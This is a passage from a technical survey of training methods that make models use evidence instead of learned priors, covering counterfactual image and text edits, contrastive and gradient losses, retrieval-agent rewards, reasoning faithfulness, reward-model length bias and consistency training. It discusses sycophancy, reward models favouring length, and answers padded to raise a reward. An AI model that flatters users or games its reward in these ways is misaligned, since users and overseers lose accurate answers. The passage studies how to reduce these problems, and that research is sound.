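5. The model trains on the original photograph with the answer "four", and on the photograph without the critical objects with the new target, which may give every answer a score of zero.

A second version masks a word in the question instead. In a question about the colour of a man's tie, it masks "tie" and changes the target to "not green". Each training example gets one of the two treatments at random.

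Steps 2 and 4 rely on the model that the method is meant to correct. A model that answers "four" from the question alone will give that answer in step 4 whichever objects it sees. If step 3 has picked a table by mistake, the model trains on a photograph of four chairs with the target "not four". The filter in step 1 makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out.

Chen and colleagues added CSS to four models and tested them on VQA-CP v2:

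| Base model | Without CSS | Masked words | Masked objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 40.05 | 40.98 | 41.16 |
| UpDn with bias product | 39.86 | 40.73 | 49.65 | 48.32 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 45.23 | 46.31 | 46.00 | 46.67 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin and penalty | 52.45 | 56.66 | 58.23 | 58.95 |

CSS adds only 1.5 points to the plain model, probably because a model can fit both versions of an example without counting. It can give the usual answer whenever some chairs are visible and withhold it when they are missing. The gains are large when CSS is combined with another method that reduces reliance on the prior.

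About two-thirds of the 6.5-point gain over Learned-Mixin comes from yes/no questions, where accuracy rises from 69.81% to 84.37%. Random guessing that inverts the training frequencies does almost as well on these questions, so the rise could come largely from a reversed prior. Chen and colleagues also compared their settings on the test set. When they retrained the model on VQA v2, CSS lowered accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%.

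### Adding a contrastive loss

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) fixes two problems in CSS. Detected objects often overlap, so a hidden chair may still be visible in the box around the table. The new version therefore also hides any object that overlaps a critical one by 60% or more. The second change replaces the all-or-nothing target with a graded one. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 from the critical objects alone, the target for "four" without them is 0.1.

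The larger change is a contrastive loss, which compares several examples at once. For each original example, the program picks a positive, another example with the same question type and answer. It then assembles four negatives: the positive with its critical objects masked, the positive with a critical word masked, a random example with a different answer, and an example whose image comes from elsewhere. The global version of the loss is

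L = −ln[ exp(s₊) / ( exp(s₊) + Σ exp(s₋) ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the model's answer scores for the original and the positive, and each s₋ is the similarity between the original and a negative. If all five similarities are equal, the loss is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.43, and the model gains nothing by driving its scores to extremes.

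The local version considers only the correct answer's probability, p for the original and pₙ for each negative:

L = −ln[ exp(p) / ( exp(p) + Σ pₙ · exp(pₙ) ) ]

If the grounded chair model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on all four negatives, its loss is 0.51. The shortcut model, which gives "four" a probability of 0.85 on the negatives, has a loss of 1.44. The factor pₙ puts more weight on negatives where the model still gives "four" a high probability.

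| Training | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.45 | 61.64 |
| with CSS | 58.95 | 59.91 |
| with repaired CSS | 59.54 | 59.96 |
| with repaired CSS and the global loss | 61.66 | 62.37 |

The contrastive loss adds 2.1 points on VQA-CP and more than recovers the accuracy lost on VQA v2. Careful masking contributes little to these gains. The VQA-CP score is 60.74 with only the two random negatives and 61.13 with only the two masked ones. The researchers used a single random seed, so this 0.4-point gap may be due to chance.

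For plain UpDn, the local loss raises the VQA-CP score from 40.84 to 56.55, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain comes from yes/no and number questions. On GQA-OOD, the benchmark by Kervadec and colleagues that scores rare answers separately, the full method with the local loss raises UpDn's accuracy on those answers only from 42.90 to 43.37.

It is also doubtful that the original CSS made models use the right objects. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the most influential object matched the nouns in the question and answer. In their 2020 measurements, CSS raised this score from 29.67 to 33.43 for the Learned-Mixin model. In the 2021 measurements, it lowered the score from 17.81 to 16.54. Masking only objects raised it slightly, to 18.14, and the repaired version of CSS raised it to 18.81. The measure favours CSS, because CSS uses the same similarity to choose which objects to mask.

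### People as editors

Human editors can revise an input so that its correct answer changes, instead of just removing the evidence for the answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones. Workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some inserted sarcastic quotation marks, and others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. They took about five minutes per revision and earned $0.65 for each.

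Before the revisions were added, simple classifiers had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so each genre word now appeared equally often under both labels and stopped predicting the answer. The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. BERT is a language model trained in advance on a large body of text, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network trained here from scratch.

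| Model and data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, with revisions | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with revisions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

BERT loses 1.7 points on the original reviews and gains 3.6 to 5.1 on text from other sources. Those gains are better evidence than the improvement on revised reviews, because the same pool of workers wrote the revisions for both training and testing.

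Kaushik and colleagues also edited SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the task is to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypothesis got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 original pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. After training on an equally large set that included the edited pairs, it got 44.0% right, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different premises and labels.

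### Using the direction of an edit

Ordinary training shuffles the data, so the model never learns that two examples form a pair. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, recover this information. The difference between an example and its edited copy shows which change to the input should change the answer. Their loss trains the model to be most sensitive in that direction:

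L_GS = 1 − (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖)

Here g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, which points in the direction that increases the output fastest, and ĝ is the direction given by the pair. The loss is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The program multiplies this loss by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss.

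Consider a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a person. It receives two numbers, one for person-like shapes and one for a dining table. The training set has a person at a table, (1, 1), and an empty room, (0, 0). An editor removes the person from the first photograph, giving (0, 1) with the label "no person". Two classifiers fit all three photographs, answering "person" when the score is positive:

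| Score | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | New photograph: person, no table (1, 0) | L_GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·person + 1.5·table − 2.5 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −0.5, wrong | 0.2 |
| 2·person − 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1, right | 0 |

The edited photograph alone doesn't stop the first classifier from requiring a table. Gradient supervision prevents this because the edit's direction is (1, 0), while the classifier's gradient, (2, 1.5), points partly toward the table.

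The printed definition, ĝ = xⱼ − xᵢ, is the step from an example to its counterfactual, and it has the wrong sign in one direction. From the empty table to the person, it correctly gives (1, 0), but from the person to the empty table it gives (−1, 0), which trains the output to rise as the person disappears. In a linear classifier, these two targets cancel exactly. Multiplying the step by the change in label, yⱼ − yᵢ, fixes this. The published gains suggest that the experiments used a correct sign.

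Teney and colleagues tested the loss on the edited film reviews and on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset that a program had edited to erase objects. The COCO figures are mean average precision, which measures how well the model identifies the objects present.

| Training | Reviews, original | Reviews, edited | COCO, original | COCO, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edited examples | 82.6 | 55.3 | 71.8 | 58.1 |
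| with edited examples | 82.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 64.0 |
| and gradient supervision | 83.8 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
| the same, with random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 71.8 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on edited examples comes from the data, and the gradient loss adds one to three points. The random pairs, which serve as a control, remove the benefit on COCO and reduce the review classifier to guessing, so the correct direction matters.

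The results for visual question answering are weaker. Teney and colleagues masked the regions that people had looked at and set the target score for every answer to zero, much as CSS does. On VQA-CP questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, training on the masked examples raised UpDn's accuracy from 43.3 to 45.0, but adding gradient supervision lowered it to 44.7. When the model saw only the relevant regions, gradient supervision lowered accuracy from 40.6 to 38.3. Masking many regions at once may be too large a change for a loss based on the gradient, which describes the model's behaviour only near a single input.

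### Features that nobody edited

Each edit also teaches the model to ignore the features left unchanged. This is intended when the unchanged feature is a film's genre, but the feature may be part of the evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about two children eating pizza. A worker turns the hypothesis that the two children are eating into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. If every worker changes the verb, numbers appear equally often under both labels, and the model learns to ignore them.

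Their argument uses a linear model with three features. Let the verb and the number be robust features, whose relation to the label always holds, and let the third be spurious. Each feature has an average of +m for one label and −m for the other, with a variance of 1 around it. Take m = 0.6 for the verb, 0.8 for the number and 1 for the spurious feature. An edit to the verb shifts its average from +0.6 to −0.6, or the reverse, and flips the label. The number stays where it was, so its correlation with the label is positive in the originals, equally negative in the copies, and zero overall. Least-squares regression then gives these weights:

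| Training data | Verb | Number | Spurious | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| with edits to the verb only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| with edits to verb and number | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the spurious feature is random. Editing both robust features produces the ideal model. Editing only the verb makes the model ignore the number as well as the spurious feature, and its error is higher than with no editing.

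Partial edits help in this model if they cover more than half of the robust signal. Let a be the squared average of the edited feature, with the squared averages of all robust features adding up to 1. The error is then (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which exceeds the unedited model's 1/6 when a is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but the last step of their proof omits the correlation between the two robust features. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but partial edits are harmful over a smaller range of a than they report.

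To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time:

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: text inserted | Test: phrase replaced | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
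| text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helps with insertions but lowers accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, does the least harm. These effects depend on the task and the amount of data. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, training on replaced words beat the baseline for every type of edit. When edits made up only 10% of 7,000 SNLI examples, most of the harm disappeared, presumably because the ordinary examples kept the unedited features useful.

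Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, hypotheses containing "not" or "no" are mostly contradictions, and workers editing the examples often created contradictions by adding such words. On examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the original data and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

Human edits may not be worth their cost. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples. Stronger models may benefit less. Joshi and He tested models on a dataset from other sources and found that training on edited examples changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pre-training,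 from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### Letting models write the edits

If crowd workers make too few kinds of edit, a language model might supply more. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews. Models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on the crowd workers' edits on most tests with text from other sources, but worse on tests with human-edited text.

Generated edits often fail to change the label, though, and a failed edit that keeps its intended label teaches the classifier to change its answer for no reason. *iFlip* (2026) feeds the result of each attempt back to the language model so it can try again. On a news classification task, this raised the rate of successful flips by 157.5% over three simpler methods, so at least some of those methods must have failed more often than they succeeded. Restricting the edits brings back the problem of narrow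 coverage. *SALAD* (2025) tells the language model to alter only the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy, which may leave other evidence unedited.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that generated edits made topic classifiers generally more robust across languages. Most of this work trains fairly small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), researchers have done little research on counterfactual examples for fine-tuning large language models.

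Images are harder to edit reliably. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports many rejected images, which is consistent with generators reverting to familiar colours and shapes when asked for unusual ones. The researchers also passed the ordinary images through the same generator, because if only the counterfactual images were synthetic, a model could learn to give the unusual answer whenever a picture looked synthetic.

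*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) avoids editing by pairing each scan with a real one that looks similar but has a different answer. Imperfect edits don't always matter, however. In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), training on about 20,900 generated image-caption pairs improved the matching of images to captions, even on ordinary test data, and discarding the pairs that people had labelled incorrectly made little difference.

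Small amounts of data can also help in robotics, where a policy may follow visual cues instead of the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that adding one or two demonstrations of each unusual instruction generally raised success, though it ran only ten trials per condition.

### When edited images alone did not help

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of training on edited images from the effect of a loss on the difference between the original and edited images. A language model chose a wrong answer that one local edit to the image could make correct, an image editor made the edit, and another model checked it. Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 2,959 were kept.

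The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The teacher here was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. Besides matching the teacher on each image, the student had to match how the teacher's probabilities changed between the images:

L_trans = KL( softmax(ln S_A − ln S_B) ‖ softmax(ln T_A − ln T_B) )

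S and T are the student's and teacher's distributions, and A and B are the original and edited images. Suppose the teacher gives "four" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of four chairs and 0.1 on an edited copy with three, with the remaining probability on "three". A student relying on a shortcut gives "four" 0.9 on the original and 0.85 on the copy. The softmax turns the teacher's change between images into probabilities of 0.99 for "four" and 0.01 for "three", and the student's into 0.61 and 0.39, for a loss of about 1.04. If a student favours "four" by the same factor on both images, that factor cancels, so this term neither teaches nor removes a shared prior. The student has to learn or unlearn that prior by matching the teacher on each image.

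| Training | Both images right | Average of seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.64 | 77.29 |
| distillation on original images | 60.61 | 79.81 |
| on original and edited images | 59.12 | 79.43 |
| and the loss on the change | 65.82 | 80.97 |

Adding the edited images without the new loss did not bring the gain that extra data should bring. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, but that is only nine of the 594 test pairs and may be chance. With the new loss on the change, the student got 31 more pairs right than after training on original images alone. The test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs, which favours the method, and the gain on other benchmarks is much smaller.

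Sun and colleagues also checked whether the student had learned to react to every edit. They kept the image pairs but asked about something the edit had not changed. Accuracy on these questions was 66.45% after distillation on original images and 73.60% with the full method.

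## The same demands on text: passages, reasoning steps and reward models

When the evidence is text, a program can delete it word by word, hide a whole passage, or change what the passage states. Changing "four chairs" to "three chairs" in an inventory only requires replacing one word and, unlike most edits to a photograph, leaves no visible trace.

### Questions with most of their words missing

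A text counterpart of PAPO's sensitivity term appeared seven years before PAPO. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla and asked what he spent an investor's money on, one model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. People's scores on this task fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the shortened questions.

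The researchers then fine-tuned their models to maximise

Σ ln f(y | x) + λ · Σ H( f(· | x̃) )

where f is the model's probability, y the correct answer, x a full input and x̃ a shortened one. The second sum rewards uncertainty when the words are missing, whereas PAPO penalises uncertainty when the image is masked. Entropy has a maximum, so a model can't increase this reward without limit.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words left before | Words left after |
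|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading comprehension | 77.41 | 78.03 | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| natural language inference | 85.71 | 85.72 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| visual question answering | 61.61 | 61.54 | 2.30 | 2.87 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and the models need somewhat more of the input to keep their predictions. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same length does not produce this improvement, so the choice of what to remove matters here, unlike in the experiments with HINT and SCR. Still, a model that needs only 2.2 words of a sentence to keep its prediction is using little of the sentence.

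It isn't obvious what a model should do with the question "did", so in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used altered questions that mostly still made sense. Their example passage describes how the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model BERT still answered "San Mateo" and gave that answer a probability of 99%, up from 98%. They counted an attack as successful if a search through such substitutions found a question that made the original answer more probable. In a manual check, 84% of the successful attacks that swapped names produced valid questions that needed a different answer or had none.

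As a remedy, they added altered questions to the training loss with "no answer" as the target. They either drew these at random or searched for ones that fooled the current model:

| Training | Successful attacks, % | F1, answerable | Score, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| with random altered questions | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| with questions found by search | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

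F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The overall score doesn't show the loss of 4.9 points on answerable questions in the second row. Some of the drop in successful attacks may therefore come from the model declining to answer more often.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They trained a model on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, so it could answer any "how many" question by picking the only number. They then tested it on passages with several numbers. Adding altered questions to the training raised its F1 from 48.0 to 58.9, which closed about a third of the gap to a model trained without this bias (80.5). All the test questions had answers, so declining more often could only have lowered the score.

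### Passages that contradict the model's memory

A large language model can also answer from facts it memorised in pre-training. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, set out which source should win. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), has two rules:

relevant passage: M′(c + q) = a

irrelevant passage: M′(c + q) = M(q)

Here q is the question, c the passage, a the answer that the passage supports, M the pre-trained model and M′ the fine-tuned one. The first rule demands sensitivity and the second invariance. The training data come from four steps:

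1. The pre-trained model answers each question without a passage, and the program records the answer.
2. A language model invents a plausible false answer. For the country where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, it replaces "Hungary" with "Russia".
3. The program changes every "Hungary" in the passage to "Russia" and sets the target to "Russia (from context)".
4. It also pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer. The target is then the recorded answer from step 1, followed by "(irrelevant context)".

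Step 4 keeps the model's own answer even if it is wrong. Most datasets instead use the correct answer as the target for every passage. If the passage doesn't contain that answer, the model can only lower its loss by relying on memory, which teaches it to ignore passages. Li and colleagues measured this effect by checking how often models adopted the false answer from an altered passage. They used questions that all the pre-trained models could answer from memory. None of the models in this table had seen altered passages in training:

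| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| correct answer as the target for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, loose check of relevance | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets, stricter check | 33% | 54% |
| the same, without the dataset with the noisiest passages | 52% | 69% |

Cleaner data alone more than tripled how often PaLM 62B adopted the false answer in the passage. With altered passages as well, the largest model, PaLM 540B, adopted it 24 times as often as after the usual fine-tuning. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the usual rate must have been about 4% at most. Larger models generally ignored the passage more often.

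Training on the second rule also helped PaLM 540B, which avoided taking answers from irrelevant passages six times as often as it did after the usual fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as often as before any fine-tuning. This test covers only invariance, so it is informative only alongside the first test. The altered passages did not seem to corrupt the models' memory. Without a passage, PaLM 540B gave the planted false answer to 0.7% of the questions, compared with 0.6% before training.

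KAFT teaches a model to follow a relevant passage even if the passage is false. In one example, the passage lists Roger Waters of Pink Floyd as a member of the Rolling Stones, and the trained model answers accordingly. This is useful if the passage corrects an outdated fact and harmful if the passage is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest ranking several sources by trustworthiness but did not train a model to do so.

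### Rewards for using what a search returned

Many current systems search for their own evidence, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. In *Clearing the FoG* (2026), agents that search a database of linked facts earn an extra reward for finding the supporting facts, since a reward for the final answer doesn't measure this. Removing the most important evidence reward lowered coverage of those facts by 5.4 and 7.2 points on two benchmarks, and answer accuracy by 2.6 and 3.6 points. *GRACE* (2026) similarly rewards a model for extracting sentences that match the correct evidence. But a model could find the right evidence and then answer from memory without lowering either evidence reward.

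The closest counterpart to PAPO is Contextual Information Policy Optimization, or CIPO. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, compare how likely the agent's next step is with and without access to the passages it has just retrieved:

s = 1/m · [ ln π(a | h, E) − ln π(a | h, E masked) ]

Here a is the next piece of reasoning and search query, m is its length in tokens, h is everything before the search results, and E is the retrieved passages. To mask E, the program blocks attention to it, as PGPO does with images. If a step were the single word "four", and the passages raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the score would be 1.10. A rise from 0.85 to 0.9 would score 0.06. Without the division by length, the average score is the KL divergence that PAPO estimates.

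CIPO uses the score as a fixed reward, so training makes high-scoring steps more common but doesn't directly lower their probability under the mask. It also standardises the scores within each group of attempts, which limits the influence of extreme values but makes the reward relative, as in PGPO. Some steps therefore score above average even if every attempt largely ignores the passages.

The published formulas also seem to credit the wrong step. If the agent retrieves passages in its third turn, the score measures how much those passages affect the fourth. But the formulas add that score to the returns of the third turn and earlier ones, so they reward the search rather than the reasoning that used its results. Guo and colleagues say their method rewards that reasoning, and their code may do so.

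An agent can also depend heavily on a passage that is irrelevant or wrong, and only the reward for the final answer discourages this. Guo and colleagues report that CIPO made agents rely less on prior beliefs in their reasoning and beat earlier methods on most of seven question-answering benchmarks.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use labels to restrict the reward to the right documents. For each response y, the program removes the supporting documents one at a time and finds the one whose removal hurts most:

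E(y) = ln P(y | q, D) − min over d of ln P(y | q, D without d)

D is the full set of documents, and d is a document that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. For a response of T tokens, the reward is E(y)/√T if E(y) exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Without the division, a model could increase its reward by padding its answer with repeated quotations. Dividing by T would strongly favour short answers, so the square root is a compromise. An E(y) of 10 nats gives a reward of 1.0 for a response of 100 tokens and 2.0 for one of 25.

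The researchers also wanted to avoid rewarding "faithfully wrong" answers, which rely on a document but are incorrect. They rescale the rewards in each group to run from 0 to 1 and multiply them by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. For example:

| Response | Reward before rescaling | Rescaled | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| correct | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
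| correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |

The third response is correct but gets no more reward than the wrong one. That makes sense if the model answered from memory. But if two documents give the number of chairs, removing either one changes little, so a well-grounded answer also gets a low reward.

Tan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. On PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory, their reward improved accuracy by more than three points over comparable training.

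An ordinary reward for correct answers can also teach a model to follow evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a controlled setting where the researchers know both the model's prior and the evidence. The base models hedged between the two, but after reinforcement learning they chose the evidence when it should outweigh the prior. As the title implies, this requires the model to sometimes follow the evidence successfully during training.

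### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not depend on it. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tested this by replacing the reasoning. In one example, the question is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. The original reasoning is that Poseidon is a god of the sea and Vulcan is a god of fire. The replacement comes from a question about Neptune, also a sea god, and supports the opposite answer. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning.

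Their method, FRODO, trains two small models. The first learns to write reasoning, using DPO with correct reasoning as the preferred response and altered or irrelevant reasoning as the rejected one. The second reads the question x and the reasoning r, and learns to answer from three losses:

- L₁ = −ln P(y | x, r) teaches it to give the correct answer y after correct reasoning.
- L₂ = −ln P(y′ | x, r′) teaches it to give a different answer y′ after altered reasoning r′.
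- L₃ = max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)]) lowers the score h of the correct answer after altered reasoning, until it is at least 1 below the score after correct reasoning.

L₃ is a capped sensitivity term, much like SIVA-RL's. The first minus sign here is a plus sign in the paper. Taken literally, the plus sign would train the model to prefer the correct answer after the wrong reasoning, contrary to the paper's stated aim.

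A T5 model with 770 million parameters answered 68.4% of StrategyQA's yes/no questions correctly when trained with FRODO, up from 63.6% with ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 2.1 and 3.7 points. The 3-billion-parameter T5 gained 17 points, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

To measure dependence, the researchers subtracted accuracy with altered reasoning from accuracy with the original reasoning. GPT-4 wrote both versions. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, the differences in percentage points were:

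| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| with written reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without L₂ | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without L₃ | 36.2 | 30.6 |

A more accurate model has more correct answers to lose, so this difference can grow even if the model uses the reasoning in the same way. On StrategyQA, the difference is 49% of the model's reported accuracy with both FRODO (39.9 of 82.1) and ordinary fine-tuning (32.2 of 65.1). On QuaRel, it is 33% with FRODO and 35% with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from reasoning that the small models wrote themselves, but it leaves little evidence that FRODO made correct answers depend more on the reasoning.

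Following altered reasoning isn't always desirable, either. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 often recognised that the altered steps were wrong and still solved the problem correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21 points, while ChatGPT's fell by 56, so GPT-4 was less faithful by this measure. L₂ trains a model to accept whatever reasoning it receives, which could make it worse at catching mistakes.

The quality of the reasoning improved only slightly. In a manual check of 100 examples, the share of relevant reasoning rose from 74% to 77% on one dataset and 54% to 59% on another. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't reveal a model's internal reasoning. FRODO's second model reads text from the first, so its dependence on that text doesn't show that the text describes how a single model reached its answer.

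### Reward models that prefer length or style

A reward model scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people or models have marked the better one. If the better responses also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to score longer responses higher. The model trained on its scores may then write longer responses that are no better.

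*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which adds two kinds of answer pairs to a reward model's training data. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, Crome attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question and marks them as tied. For example, two answers about vaccines, one better than the other, should tie as answers to "How do I boil an egg?"

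The program therefore never edits length or style directly, and nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. If making an answer less accurate also made it shorter, the tie discourages the reward model from learning that shorter is worse. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

L = −Σ ln σ(Δ) − λ/2 · Σ [ ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ) ]

The first sum covers pairs in which one answer is better, and the second covers ties. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a tied pair contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward the model for scoring tied answers differently.

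The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench, for versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters that compare two answers directly:

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 81.22 |
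| RRM | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 82.54 |
| Crome | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |

Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. When the reward model scores each answer separately, Crome still has the highest average, but on difficult chat questions it scores 65.83, below RRM's 69.15.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, tests robustness by changing inputs while preserving their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In a run where a weaker language model wrote the edits, Crome's accuracy fell from 85.15 on RewardBench to 67.90 on the changed inputs. RRM's fell from 82.53 to 64.68, and ordinary training's from 80.61 to 59.97. The relative losses were 20%, 22% and 26%. Crome is therefore clearly more robust than ordinary training, but its lead over RRM on changed inputs comes mostly from higher overall accuracy.

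Both kinds of pairs contribute. Of the variants tested, the one without tied pairs did worst on both benchmarks. With unrelated questions, however, a reward model can learn to score two answers equally whenever both are off-topic and still prefer longer answers when they are on topic. Another variant prevents this by keeping the original question and rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in content, while keeping much of the worse answer's style. This variant did best on reWordBench, but the one with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

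### Training only for stability: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a failure of invariance. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 + 2?" should give the same answer when the user adds that they prefer "5".

They compare two forms of training. In the first, the model answers the plain question, then learns to give the same response when the prompt includes the user's opinion. In the second, it learns to match its internal activations across the two prompts, by minimizing the average squared distance between them over the words that both prompts share at the end. An earlier test suggested that this could work. Overwriting a small model's activations with those from the plain question raised how often it resisted the user's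 suggestion from 49% to 86%.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the trained models resisted a wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on the same exam, MMLU, without suggestions:

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resists | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| matching responses | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
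| matching activations | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| responses from an older model | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

Both forms helped Gemma considerably without lowering its accuracy. Gemini was already fairly resistant and improved less, and its accuracy fell by one to three points. Training on an older model's responses did far more damage, which supports using the model's own current responses as targets.

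The target has the same form as KAFT's rule for irrelevant passages, which is to answer as if the extra text were absent. If the model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to repeat its mistake more consistently. The target also has no counterpart to KAFT's first rule, so the training doesn't teach the model when to change its answer, even though a user who writes "I think it's B, because you misread the second row" may be pointing out a real error.

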